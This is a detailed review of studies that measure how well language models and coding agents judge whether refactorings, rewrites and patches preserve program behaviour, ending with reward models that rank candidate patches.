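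The scoring was also stricter than a plain yes or no. A model that called a compilation error a behaviour change got no credit, even though it had raised an alarm. A model that reported a behaviour change also had to write a test that exposed it, and the researchers ran that test. A developer who only wants a warning cares more about how often a model called a faulty refactoring correct. Gheyi and colleagues give a breakdown of errors over five runs that makes it possible to work this out:

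| Model | Behaviour changes accepted | Compilation errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 205 (4.9%) | 16 of 925 (1.7%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 of 205 (3.9%) | 116 of 925 (12.5%) |

By this measure both models missed few of the behaviour changes in these tiny programs.

The result depends on the model's settings. With its temperature set to 0, so that it always chose the most likely next word, GPT-5.4 classified only 24 of the 41 behaviour changes correctly and accepted 15 of the other 17 as safe.

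Remembering the bugs from training may also have helped the models, because the bug reports are public and some date back to 2005. Gheyi and colleagues tested how much the exact text mattered by adding harmless clutter, such as comments and unused variables, to the original programs, and the scores barely changed. But they acknowledge that a model that remembered a bug would probably still recognise it despite a few extra lines.

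### Safe refactorings and larger projects

All 226 refactorings in the main Java set are faulty, so the accuracy figures measure detection but not false alarms. A program that always answered "compilation error" would score 81.9%, slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B.

Gheyi and colleagues measured false alarms separately on 50 safe refactorings of small, automatically generated programs. They confirmed that the refactorings were safe by compiling them and running SafeRefactor, which generates tests to look for differences in behavior. GPT-OSS-20B accepted 43 of the 50 and GPT-5.4 accepted 48, which gives false-alarm rates of 14% and 4%. GPT-5.4 was allowed to reason before answering in this test but not in the main one, so its results in the two tests aren't strictly comparable. Because the sample is small, the true rate for GPT-5.4 could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%.

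Both of GPT-5.4's false alarms again came from the definition of behaviour. The model's tests used reflection, a Java feature that lets a program look up fields by name, so they detected differences in fields outside the public interface. A sentence in the prompt ruling out reflection might have prevented both.

The researchers then tried the diff-only approach on 44 refactorings in five open-source Java projects of 38,000 to 674,000 lines. GPT-5.4 accepted 24, flagged 2, and answered UNKNOWN for the other 18. In many of the UNKNOWN cases, the refactoring had renamed, moved or removed something that other files could use, and the diff didn't show all the uses.

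Two of the researchers reviewed every answer. They found no firm evidence to support the two flags, and they judged that the visible code supported the 24 acceptances. They had no independent check of the whole projects, so these results can't provide an error rate.

In the Python experiment, GPT-5.2 had to answer yes or no and flagged 91% of the diffs, while in the Java experiment, GPT-5.4 could answer UNKNOWN and flagged 5%. The models, languages and prompts all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the UNKNOWN option alone. The Java prompt also required the model to identify a specific difference visible in the diff before reporting a change. Prompts for checking diffs without the surrounding code should probably include both the option and this requirement. Reviewers can then check the UNKNOWN cases against the surrounding code, separately from reports of actual faults.

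### Heavier rewriting: EquiBench

Refactoring tools make a limited range of edits. *EquiBench* covers much heavier rewriting. Wei and colleagues used it in 2025 to test 17 models on 2,400 program pairs, half equivalent and half not, divided equally into six categories. The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model overall.

| Language and type of rewriting | Average lines | o3-mini accuracy |
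|---|---|---|
| C: a compiler removes code that has no effect | 541 | 68.8% |
| CUDA (graphics processors): a compiler reorganises loops and memory use | 437 | 59.0% |
| x86-64 assembly: a search program finds a faster instruction sequence | 14 | 84.5% |
| Python contest solutions: different algorithms | 82 | 84.2% |
| Python contest solutions: renamed variables | 70 | 88.2% |
| Python contest solutions: both | 35 | 83.2% |

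Guessing would score 50%, and o3-mini averaged 78.0%. On the graphics-processor code it did only slightly better than a guess.

Its errors there were mostly equivalent pairs that it labelled non-equivalent. It correctly labelled 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. On the assembly code, the figures were 99.5% and 69.5%. Wei and colleagues conclude that models tend to label heavily restructured programs as different.

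The non-equivalent pairs in the graphics category combine code from different programs, which contributes to this pattern. A checker that judges mainly by appearance gets these pairs right because they look different, but it fails on equivalent pairs, which also look different.

A small follow-up supports this explanation. Wei and colleagues took two equivalent matrix-vector multiplication programs that o3-mini had judged correctly. One contains two instructions that make parallel threads wait for each other. They removed each instruction in turn, which creates a bug because threads can then read data too early or overwrite it too soon. The code still looked almost the same, and o3-mini called both faulty versions equivalent. It gave the right answer only after a hint about the missing instructions. Two examples can't establish a rate, but they suggest that a model that wrongly rejects large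 rewrites can also miss bugs introduced by small edits.

*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) gives newer results for two of the six categories. It tested o4-mini, o3-mini's successor, which scored 91% on pairs with renamed variables and 82% on pairs with different algorithms, close to o3-mini's results. Both models date from 2025, so the 78.0% is best read as a result for models of that period, not as a limit on current ones.

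### Small mechanical edits

Other benchmarks consist of short programs with small automatic edits, some harmless and some harmful. Models have improved quickly on these benchmarks.

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, built *SeqCoBench*, one of the first benchmarks for this task. They applied single edits to introductory Python exercises. Some edits preserve the program's behavior, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Others change it, such as replacing `+` with `-` or `and` with `or`.

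*SeqCoBench* then compared open models with simple measures of text similarity. The similarity measures should do badly here, because a harmful edit may alter a single character while a harmless one alters many lines. ChrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, scored 55.3 on average precision, a measure of how well a score ranks equivalent pairs above the others. Five of the six code models scored lower, between 33.9 and 50.8, and only the 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama beat the text measures, with 70.9. Two years later, o4-mini answered 97% of a sample of 500 *SeqCoBench* pairs correctly.

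*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by applying up to five edits in a row to contest solutions. Its benchmark, *CETBench*, has seven types of edit, each with a harmless and a harmful version. For example, reversing an `if` condition leaves the program's behaviour unchanged if the two branches are also swapped, but breaks it otherwise.

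Reported accuracy dropped sharply after the edits, especially for pairs that began as two identical copies of a program. The models had scored nearly 100% on the copies, but a checker can recognise identical text without understanding it, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how well the models read code. GPT-4o's results are more informative. After the edits, it became better at recognising non-equivalent pairs and worse at recognising equivalent ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in its overall score.

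*SCRBench* also uses one to five edits, but on the same short exercises as *SeqCoBench*. Saghatchian and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B got 99.69% of all pairs right, and the number of edits made almost no difference. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 78.56% with one edit to 60.67% with five.

Qwen3's near-perfect score depended on an instruction to reason before answering. Without it, accuracy was 98.33% with one edit but only 79.33% with five. With the instruction, accuracy at five edits rose to 99.33%. Jin and Chen's 2025 experiment couldn't show whether analysis before the verdict improves a model's judgement or only makes it more lenient. Leniency can't explain Qwen3's improvement, because half the pairs it judged were non-equivalent. But the comparison covers only one model and very simple programs.

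### Knowing that something changed, and knowing what

A developer who receives a warning also wants to know which edit to look at. Saghatchian and colleagues tested whether models could identify the type of edit responsible by giving each model the non-equivalent pairs and a list of nine edit types. Each pair contained exactly one harmful edit, and the model had to name its type.

| Model | Equivalent or not? | Names the harmful edit |
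|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.69% | 93.47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.16% | 97.07% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 94.71% | 54.44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.93% | 22.67% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.49% | 61.07% |

Mistral came within five percentage points of the best model on the first question and could usually tell that the program had changed. But it named the right edit only slightly more than half the time, often picking a harmless one instead. It was right in 94.00% of cases with a single edit, because it only had to recognise the one edit present, and in 34.89% with five edits.

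A developer who checks the edit cited in Mistral's explanation, finds it harmless and dismisses the warning would often miss a real fault. With such a model, it would be safer to treat the verdict as applying to the whole patch and review every edit. The two strongest models were much more reliable, so their explanations are a sensible place to start the review.

### Equivalent mutants

Mutation testing, which researchers have studied for decades, addresses a closely related problem. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, such as `==` replaced by `!=`. If the project's tests fail on a mutant, they have detected the change. A good test suite detects most mutants.

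Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. Estimates of their share range from 4% to 39%. These mutants make a test suite look worse than it is, and developers waste time trying to write tests that detect them. Recognising them requires judging whether a one-line edit changes the program's behaviour.

Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, tested models on 3,302 Java mutants and 1,088 C mutants, using half for training and half for testing. They scored each method by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each of the two classes and averages the two scores, so the rarer class counts as much as the more common one.

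GPT-4, prompted to answer only yes or no, scored 53.61% on Java and 19.41% on C. Answering "different" every time would have scored about 46% on Java and 14% on C. Most of the C mutants are equivalent, so a model that keeps calling them different scores very poorly.

Small models trained on the labelled examples did far better. UniXCoder, with 110 million parameters, reached 86.58% on Java, and CodeT5+ reached 91.57% on C. UniXCoder needed about 0.04 seconds per Java mutant.

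The comparison favours the trained models in two ways. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023 and answered without reasoning first. The Java mutants also come from only 19 programs, and the researchers split them at random, so the trained models' training data almost certainly included other mutants of the test programs. These models might do worse on a new codebase. Even so, a team that needs to judge thousands of similar one-line edits, and has labelled examples from its own code, may not need a large model.

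### Why the scores differ so much

The model that did best overall on *EquiBench* scored 59% on graphics-processor code, while the best model on *SCRBench* scored more than 99% on a task that sounds the same. Part of the difference is the age of the models, since *EquiBench*'s results come from early 2025. But Sun and colleagues ran the same models on several benchmarks, so their results show how much the choice of program pairs matters. Their own collection, *PolyHuman*, contains contest solutions by different people. It counts two solutions as equivalent if both pass all the tests, and as non-equivalent if only one does.

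| Python program pairs | Average lines | o4-mini | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SeqCoBench*: one small edit | 8 | 97% | 95% |
| *EquiBench*: renamed variables | 70 | 91% | 89% |
| *EquiBench*: different algorithms | 82 | 82% | 74% |
| *PolyHuman*: equivalent pairs | 35 | 80% | 66% |
| *PolyHuman*: non-equivalent pairs | 35 | 93% | 93% |

GPT-OSS-20B looks excellent on the first row, but it failed to recognise a third of the equivalent pairs when the two programs were independently written solutions to the same problem.

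Length explains only some of this, because the *PolyHuman* programs are on average half as long as those with renamed variables, yet their equivalence was harder for the models to recognise. The kind of rewriting seems to matter more. After a small edit, most lines still correspond one to one, and the checker only has to work out whether the few altered lines change what the program does. Two programs written independently to solve the same problem may share no lines, so the checker has to understand both in full before it can compare them.

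The contest labels are also less certain, because they are based only on tests. If a problem accepts several answers, two correct solutions can print different ones. Some of the models' apparent errors on these pairs may be errors in the labels. *SCRBench*'s labels are more certain, because its authors know which edits they applied and used tests to confirm the effect.

The overall score also depends on the proportion of equivalent pairs. Mistral 7B, an older small model, labeled every equivalent pair in *PolyHuman* equivalent, but also about 97% of the non-equivalent pairs. A model that does this scores close to 50% on a balanced benchmark, about the same as guessing. On a set of mostly safe refactorings, it would score high while missing almost every fault.

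Developers should predict how a checker will do on a change from the benchmark whose pairs most resemble it. Renaming a variable in a short, self-contained function resembles the pairs in *SeqCoBench* and *SCRBench*, where good models make few mistakes. Rewriting the function with a new algorithm is closer to the contest pairs, where o4-mini rejected about a fifth of the equivalent programs. None of these benchmarks covers changes to a method that other files call, because their programs are self-contained. To check such a change, the checker has to read the rest of the repository.

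## Checking a patch by reading its repository

To judge a change that other files depend on, a model has to find those files and read them. It works in a loop: it issues a command, such as a text search, reads the output and chooses the next command. A model working this way is an agent. Suppose it has to check the school website's patch, which makes `average` return 0.0 for an empty list where the old code raised an exception. It might begin by searching for every call:

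```
$ grep -rn "average(" .
./stats.py:1:def average(scores):
./report.py:12:    row.append(average(scores))
./student_page.py:31:        shown = average(scores)
```

It then opens `student_page.py` and finds this around line 31:

```python
    try:
        shown = average(scores)
    except ZeroDivisionError:
        shown = "no scores yet"
```

The agent can now predict that, after the patch, the exception will never occur and the page will show 0.0 instead of "no scores yet".

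Ugare and Chandra, two researchers at Meta, tested this kind of checking in March 2026. They gave an agent two patches for the same issue and asked it to decide whether the project's tests would give the same results for both. The agent had a command line and up to 100 steps. It could read every file in the repository, but it couldn't run the project or its tests. The researchers also disabled Git, the version-control tool, so that the agent couldn't search the project's history for the real fix.

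### A form to fill in before answering

With an ordinary prompt, the agent explains its reasoning in any format and ends with yes or no. This lets it assert things it hasn't checked. For example, it may notice that one patch edits extra files and assume that no test depends on them.

Ugare and Chandra's alternative is to put a form in the prompt, which the agent must fill in before it answers. They call this semi-formal reasoning. The agent writes in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate the repository into a formal logic, but no program checks what it writes either. Here is how the form might look for the two fixes to `average`, the developer's (Patch 1) and the maintainers' (Patch 2):

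| Field | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The prompt supplies these: patches are equivalent if the existing tests give identical results, and only those tests count | The tests are `average([]) == 0` and `average([4, 8]) == 6` |
| Premises | What each patch changes, and what the tests check | Patch 1 never divides by less than 1. Patch 2 returns 0 early if there are no scores |
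| Trace for each test | PASS or FAIL for each patch, with the path through the code that leads there, then SAME or DIFFERENT | Empty list: Patch 1 computes 0 / 1 = 0.0, which equals 0, so PASS. Patch 2 returns 0, so PASS. SAME |
| Edge cases | Unusual inputs, but only ones that the tests use | The empty list |
| Counterexample | A test that passes with one patch and fails with the other, or an argument that there is none | None, because both patches pass both tests |
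| Conclusion | The test results for each patch, then YES or NO | YES, equivalent modulo the tests |

The agent gives its verdict last, as in the prompts Jin and Chen tried in 2025 to reduce false alarms. Answering "no" also takes more work, because the counterexample field requires the agent to name a test and explain why it would fail.

The two fixes treat `None` differently, but the form omits this difference because its instructions exclude inputs that the tests don't use. This restriction is reasonable for predicting test results, but a developer who wants to know about every change in behaviour would have to remove it.

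### The Django year example

Django is a Python framework for building websites. Its date formatter has a code, `y`, for the last two digits of the year, which went wrong for years before 1000. Two patches try to fix it:

```python
# Patch 1
def y(self):
    return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]

# Patch 2
def y(self):
    return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

Python's built-in `format` function would turn the year 476 into "0476", whose last two characters are "76". Patch 2 takes the remainder of 476 divided by 100 and also produces "76". With the ordinary prompt, the agent followed this reasoning and concluded that the patches were equivalent.

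With the form, it looked up where `format` comes from. Line 340 of the same file defines another function with that name:

```python
def format(value, format_string):
    df = DateFormat(value)
    return df.format(format_string)
```

Python looks for a name in the current function first, then in the rest of the file, and then among its built-in functions. Patch 1 therefore calls Django's `format` instead of the built-in one. Django's version expects a date and treats "04d" as a date pattern in which `d` stands for the day of the month. It tries to read the `day` attribute of 476, but integers don't have one, so Python raises an exception. The test for years before 1000 fails with Patch 1 and passes with Patch 2, which gives the agent its counterexample.

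The agent's answer in this example has a section on function definitions, but the published form has no field for them, so the example's prompt may have required more than the form does. Anyone who copies the form could add a field listing every function the patch calls, with the file and line of its definition. Ugare and Chandra use a table like this in another version of the form, for answering questions about code.

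In another Django case, the agent using the form found user session tests that would fail because one patch omitted a change to the session code. The agent using the ordinary prompt had missed them.

### Results on 170 hard pairs

Most pairs of patches for the same issue are easy to tell apart, so Ugare and Chandra built a harder set from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. They paired patches that different agents had written for the same issue. In the equivalent pairs, both patches pass every test. Each non-equivalent pair contains two similar-looking patches, only one of which resolves the issue. Ugare and Chandra used Claude Opus 4.5 as the checker.

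| | Ordinary prompt | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on equivalent pairs | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy on non-equivalent pairs | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Average number of steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

The form removed almost half the errors and took about 2.8 times as many steps. The percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs. If those are the numbers, false alarms fell from 22 to 7 and missed changes from 15 to 12. Most of the improvement therefore came from recognising equivalent patches, and the drop of three in missed changes could easily be chance.

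On this evidence, the form does little to keep faulty code from getting through. The checker still accepted about one in six of the non-equivalent pairs as equivalent, often because it hadn't followed every relevant path or had overlooked part of a test. These pairs were chosen to look alike, though, so a checker should miss fewer differences in an ordinary sample.

A completed form is easier to review than a long record of searches, but it can still contain a false step. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) used program-analysis tools to verify individual steps of an agent's reasoning. On 20 questions about program equivalence, this caught 6 of the agent's 8 wrong judgments.

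### Results on 200 sampled patches

The second experiment is closer to how a training pipeline would use such a check. Ugare and Chandra sampled 200 patches that one coding agent had written for SWE-bench Verified, 100 that passed the tests and 100 that failed. They had the checker compare each one with the reference patch, and varied how much of the repository it could see and whether it had to fill in the form.

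| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the issue and the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, plus the full text of every edited file | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent with the ordinary prompt | 84.5% (21 steps) | 87.0% (20 steps) |
| Agent with the form | 91.5% (43 steps) | 93.0% (38 steps) |

For comparison, measuring how similar each patch's text was to the reference gave 73%. Even that figure is inflated, because Ugare and Chandra chose the similarity cut-off that worked best on these same 200 patches.

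Letting Opus explore the repository did not by itself improve its accuracy. It got 87.0% right as an agent and 87.5% when it was given the edited files. Its accuracy rose when it explored and also had to fill in the form. The results don't include a single call with the form, so they can't show how much of the gain depends on exploring. In a separate experiment on locating bugs, the form helped models that were given all the code, but that comparison covered only a few dozen bugs.

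The form doesn't help every model on every task. On a larger set of 90 bugs, the agent had to list the lines most likely to be at fault. Opus's first five guesses covered every faulty region for 43.3% of the bugs without the form and 47.8% with it. Sonnet's share fell from 31.1% to 30.0% with the form.

Ugare and Chandra don't split the 93.0% by class, so the 14 errors it implies could be mostly missed changes, mostly false alarms or an even mix. The difference matters to someone relying on the verdicts. The issues and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. That would affect the absolute figures more than the comparison between prompts.

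### The checker could read the tests

In both experiments, the checker could read the tests that decided whether its answer was right. In the second, it also had a correct fix to compare with. The 93% therefore doesn't measure how well a model can check a patch when no tests exist.

Reading a test helps even if the checker can't run it, because the test contains an input and the expected result. In the Django case, a test for years before 1000 gives the agent a year like 476 to trace through the code. Without the test, the agent would have to think of that case itself. It would also have nothing to put in the form's central field, which is for a trace of each test.

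Ugare and Chandra acknowledge this limit and say their next section will extend the method to cases without tests. That section instead covers locating bugs, where the agent starts from a failing test. The abstract for their June 2026 workshop presentation repeated the earlier results, and the extension doesn't seem to have appeared.

The closest the paper comes to checking patches without tests is an experiment in which an agent answers 15 questions about real code, such as whether a particular check is necessary. In the form for this task, the agent lists the functions it has read in a table, describes how data moves between them, and gives the properties of the code that matter to the question, each with evidence. It also states what evidence would exist if the opposite answer were true, and whether it looked for that evidence. Two other models graded the answers against experts' marking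 schemes. Opus scored 78.3% with the ordinary prompt and 87.0% with the form, while Sonnet barely changed, from 84.2% to 84.8%. Fifteen questions is a very small sample, and Ugare and Chandra didn't try the form on patches, though a developer without tests could adapt it for that.

Other studies withhold some of the help that Ugare and Chandra's checker had. Zeng and colleagues' system, Dockerless, explores the repository and has a reference patch, but not the tests that decide the label. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked models to compare security patches with the developers' own fixes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gave models only the issue and the patch. RETRACE, a system from August 2026, works from the issue, the patch and a record of how an agent wrote the patch (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional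 Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*).

| Study | Repository | Tests that decide the label | Reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugare and Chandra, hard pairs | yes | yes | no |
| Ugare and Chandra, sampled patches | yes | yes | yes |
| Zeng and colleagues, Dockerless | yes | no | yes |
| Wei and colleagues, PatchEval | no | no | yes |
| Li | no | no | no |
| Li and colleagues, RETRACE | only what the agent's record contains | no | no |

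### With a reference patch but without the tests

Dockerless generates two to four questions from the issue and the reference patch, about where the fix belongs, what the code should do, what evidence existing tests provide, and what else might break. Other agents then search the repository for answers. A final model call receives the issue, the reference and candidate patches, and the answers, and decides whether the candidate patch solves the issue.

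On 500 patches for SWE-bench Verified, half of them correct, the model's ROC-AUC (the chance of scoring a correct patch above a faulty one) was 81.0% when it was given questions that led it to explore the repository. Without the questions, it was 78.3%. The 2.7-point gain is small for a set of this size, and using more than four questions didn't increase it.

One possible reason is that the agents explore the repository before they receive the candidate patch. Their prompt contains the issue, the reference patch and one question. In the Django example, nothing would lead them to the local `format` function unless the reference patch used it. An agent that starts from the candidate's code is more likely to find a problem there.

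Even so, exploring the repository can help a checker accept a correct patch that looks different from the reference. Zeng and colleagues describe a fix to the colour of axis labels in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. The candidate patch used a one-line condition where the reference introduced a new variable. The agents found that the fix had to cover both the horizontal and vertical axes. Dockerless gave the candidate a score of 0.996 out of 1, while another model that hadn't looked at the repository gave it 0.035.

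In the same study, GPT-5.4 judged patches in a single call with the reference patch in view. It scored 75.9% on the SWE-bench Verified patches, but only 59.5% on 276 patches from a benchmark that covers several programming languages, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 answered only yes or no, and on a balanced set the ROC-AUC of such answers equals their accuracy, so these scores can be compared with the 86.0% that Opus reached in a single call, although the model and patches differ. GPT-5.4's results show that a reference patch doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict.

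PatchEval supports the same conclusion, although its headline figure looks better. It contains known security vulnerabilities, 230 of which come with a working environment. A patch succeeds if it blocks an attempted attack and passes ordinary tests. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged patches written by three models. Their prompts included the developer's fix and a description of the vulnerability. The judges' verdicts agreed with the test results on 76.3% to 81.1% of patches, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the patches.

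Most of the patches were faulty, however. Only 43, 52 and 44 of the three models' 230 patches passed, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the tests 77% to 81% of the time. Neither judge did noticeably better than that. The published totals and agreement rates imply roughly the following counts across the three models:

| Judge | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
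|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45 of 139 | 48 of 546 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 of 139 | 71 of 546 |

Both judges accepted passing patches more than three times as often as failing ones, so their verdicts carried some information. But about half the patches they accepted had failed, and they rejected most of the passing ones. Wei and colleagues attribute such wrong rejections mainly to patches that achieve the same protection with different code. They still consider a model judge a practical substitute for testing when an approximate answer is enough, but these counts don't support using one to decide whether to accept an individual patch.

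Without the rest of the file, the judge accepted a patch that wouldn't compile. The patch was meant to prevent an attack on Grafana, a monitoring tool written in Go. The judge approved it because the patch built the database settings with a library instead of joining pieces of text. But the patch also used the package `url`, which the file didn't import. An agent could have spotted this by reading the top of the file, and the compiler reports it immediately.

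### With only the issue and the patch

A developer with no tests usually has no reference patch either. Li's experiment covers this situation, except that the models couldn't open the repository. They saw the project's name, the issue and the patch, and judged whether the patch resolved the issue. The patches came from 35 publicly released versions of one simple coding agent, most of them running different models, on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Li calculated each judge's error rates separately for each version. These are the medians:

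| Judge | Faulty patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

Two of the judges accepted about two thirds of the faulty patches. Rates like these would give an accuracy of about 60% to 69% on an equal mix of correct and faulty patches. Opus 4.5, a much older model than GPT-6 Sol, scored 86.0% in its single call with a reference patch. The two studies used different patches, so the gap can't be attributed to the reference alone, but it is large enough that it would be unreasonable to expect 86% or 93% accuracy without one.

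The models were also too lenient with these patches, whereas in Jin and Chen's experiments with simple functions, models mostly rejected too much. A short function and its requirement contain nearly everything needed to find a fault, but a repository patch can look sensible and still fail because of code the judge hasn't seen, as with `format` in Django. That would explain the leniency, though Li didn't test whether access to the repository reduces it.

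Acceptance rates also varied widely around the medians. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of the faulty patches from one version of the agent and 69% of those from another. All three judges tended to accept a larger share of the faulty patches from versions that solved more issues, even when Li compared patches for the same issue. Faulty patches from better coding agents seem to be more convincing.

### Reconstructing the problem from the patch

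A reviewer who has just read a bug report may see what they expect to see in the patch. RETRACE tries to avoid this by having a model work out which problem the patch solves before showing the model the report. RETRACE runs after a coding agent has produced a patch and uses the agent's trajectory, the record of what the agent searched for, read and did.

Suppose a bug report states that `average` crashes on an empty list, which breaks both the student page and the class report. An agent responds by making the student page skip the calculation when there are no scores. RETRACE would check this in three steps:

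1. **Forward reconstruction.** The model reads the report and the trajectory, but not the patch. It writes down the evidence the agent found, the reasoning that connects it to the bug, and the intended repair. Here the intended repair might be to handle empty lists wherever the site calls `average`.
2. **Backward reconstruction.** The model reads the patch and the trajectory, with the report and any restatement of it removed. It describes the problem that the patch appears to solve: "The student page crashes when a student has no scores."
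3. **Reconciliation.** The model compares this description with the real report and labels the match Same, Partial or Different. Here it is Partial, because the class report still crashes. The model also compares the patch with the intended repair to see whether the reasoning or the code went wrong.

RETRACE then submits the patch or returns it to the agent with specific instructions, in this case to fix the class report too. The agent revises the patch and RETRACE checks it again, until the patch passes or the agent reaches the revision limit.

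None of the three steps runs code, and RETRACE needs no test suite or reference patch. But the coding agent works through a command line and can run programs while it writes the patch and again after it receives feedback. If it wrote a script to reproduce the bug, RETRACE could read the output in the trajectory. The published results therefore don't show how well RETRACE would work in a project that nobody can run.

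Li and colleagues measured how many of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified an agent solved with and without RETRACE. They also tried Self-Refine, in which the model reviews its patch against the original report and revises it.

| Model writing the patches | Agent alone | With Self-Refine | With RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 281 (56.2%) | 274 (54.8%) | 316 (63.2%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 379 (75.8%) | 370 (74.0%) | 397 (79.4%) |

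Ordinary self-review made the results slightly worse, while RETRACE improved them. With OpenHands, a different coding agent, both methods helped. On 120 issues, GPT-5 mini solved 45 alone, 64 with Self-Refine and 68 with RETRACE, so most of its gain came from reviewing the patch at all. MiniMax M2.5 solved 75 alone, 77 with Self-Refine and 84 with RETRACE, so most of its gain required RETRACE.

A smaller test with the original agent suggests that both reconstructions help. GPT-5 mini solved 60 of the 120 issues alone, 68 with either the forward or the backward step added, and 73 with the full system. Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few issues may not recur in repeat runs.

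All these figures count issues solved after revision, and Li and colleagues never report how often the verdicts were right. The 35 extra solved issues could come from accurate verdicts, or from a checker that raises many false alarms, as long as the agent usually leaves correct code intact when it revises. Determining which would require comparing RETRACE's first verdict on each patch with the test results for the unrevised patch.

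## Ranking candidate patches with scoring models

A coding agent can attempt the same issue many times and produce a different patch each time. If only some of the patches are correct, the developer has to choose among them. A yes-or-no checker may accept several patches or none, which leaves the developer no basis for preferring one. A scoring model gives each patch a score, so the developer can rank them.

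Teams that train coding models can also keep the highest-scoring attempts as examples for a model to imitate or use each score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Turning YES and NO into a number

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A yes-or-no verdict keeps only the chosen token, while a scoring model, or scorer, uses the probabilities:

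$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

Suppose a scorer reads a patch to `average` and gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens. The score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. For a second patch the probabilities are 0.72 and 0.08, so the score is 0.90. A checker would answer YES to both, but the scorer ranks the second patch higher. (Software usually reports the logarithms of the probabilities, here about −0.51 and −1.61 for the first patch, so a program has to convert them back first.)

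In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model on about 100,000 attempts by Qwen3-Coder and Claude models to fix issues. They labelled each attempt by running the issue's fail-to-pass tests. The scoring model reads the patch and the agent's whole trajectory, and learns to answer YES if the tests passed and NO if they failed. It can then score new patches without tests, though faults in the tests used for training affect its scores.

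On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% of the issues with one attempt each. When it made 32 attempts and the scorer chose one, it solved 74.6%. For the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the share rose from 51.6% to 62.0%.

These trajectories, like those that RETRACE reads, include the output of programs the agent ran, so the scorer would have less evidence in a project that nobody can run.

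Trajectories are also long, so a scorer with a context window of 32,000 tokens could read only 12.5% of the attempts and could not choose any of the others. With 256,000 tokens it could read them all, and the share of issues solved rose from 67.4% to 74.4%.

Extra attempts help only if the scorer is good enough. When Shum and colleagues trained scorers on fewer than 5,000 examples, results sometimes got worse as the number of attempts grew. A single faulty patch can be chosen over correct ones if the scorer mistakenly rates it highest, and each extra attempt is another chance to produce such a patch.

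### Two scorers that chose equally well

Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers, A and B, each trained on a different mix of 20,000 attempts. Choosing patches with A raised the share of issues solved by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for B. They then used each scorer to provide the rewards in reinforcement learning. The coding model improved smoothly with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

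When choosing a patch, only the top-ranked one for each issue matters. In reinforcement learning, every attempt's score affects what the model learns, so mistakes further down the ranking matter too. Two other measures take these scores into account.

AUC, or ROC-AUC, is the chance that a correct patch scores above a faulty one. Suppose two correct patches score 0.9 and 0.4, and two faulty ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct patch scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 0.75. Scorer A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's.

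Calibration concerns the size of the scores. A scorer is well calibrated if about 70% of the patches that it scores near 0.7 are correct, and likewise for other scores. To measure the expected calibration error (ECE), Shum and colleagues sort the attempts into ten bins by score. In each bin they take the gap between the average score and the share of correct attempts, and then they average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

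$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_m - \text{average score}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of attempts in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose 50 patches score 0.9 and 30 of them are correct, while another 50 score 0.2 and 10 of them are correct. The gaps between the score and the fraction correct are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15. Scorer B's ECE was about three times A's.

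A scorer can rank patches well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score would not change the chosen patch or the AUC, but a score of 0.45 would indicate the same chance of correctness as 0.9 did before.

B was worse on both measures, so it is unclear how much calibration contributed to the collapse. Some training methods cancel simple calibration errors. Zeng and colleagues, for example, subtract the average score of all attempts at an issue and divide by their standard deviation, which would undo the halving. This step does not change the order of the scores, so if a faulty patch scores higher than a correct one, the model still receives more reward for the faulty patch.

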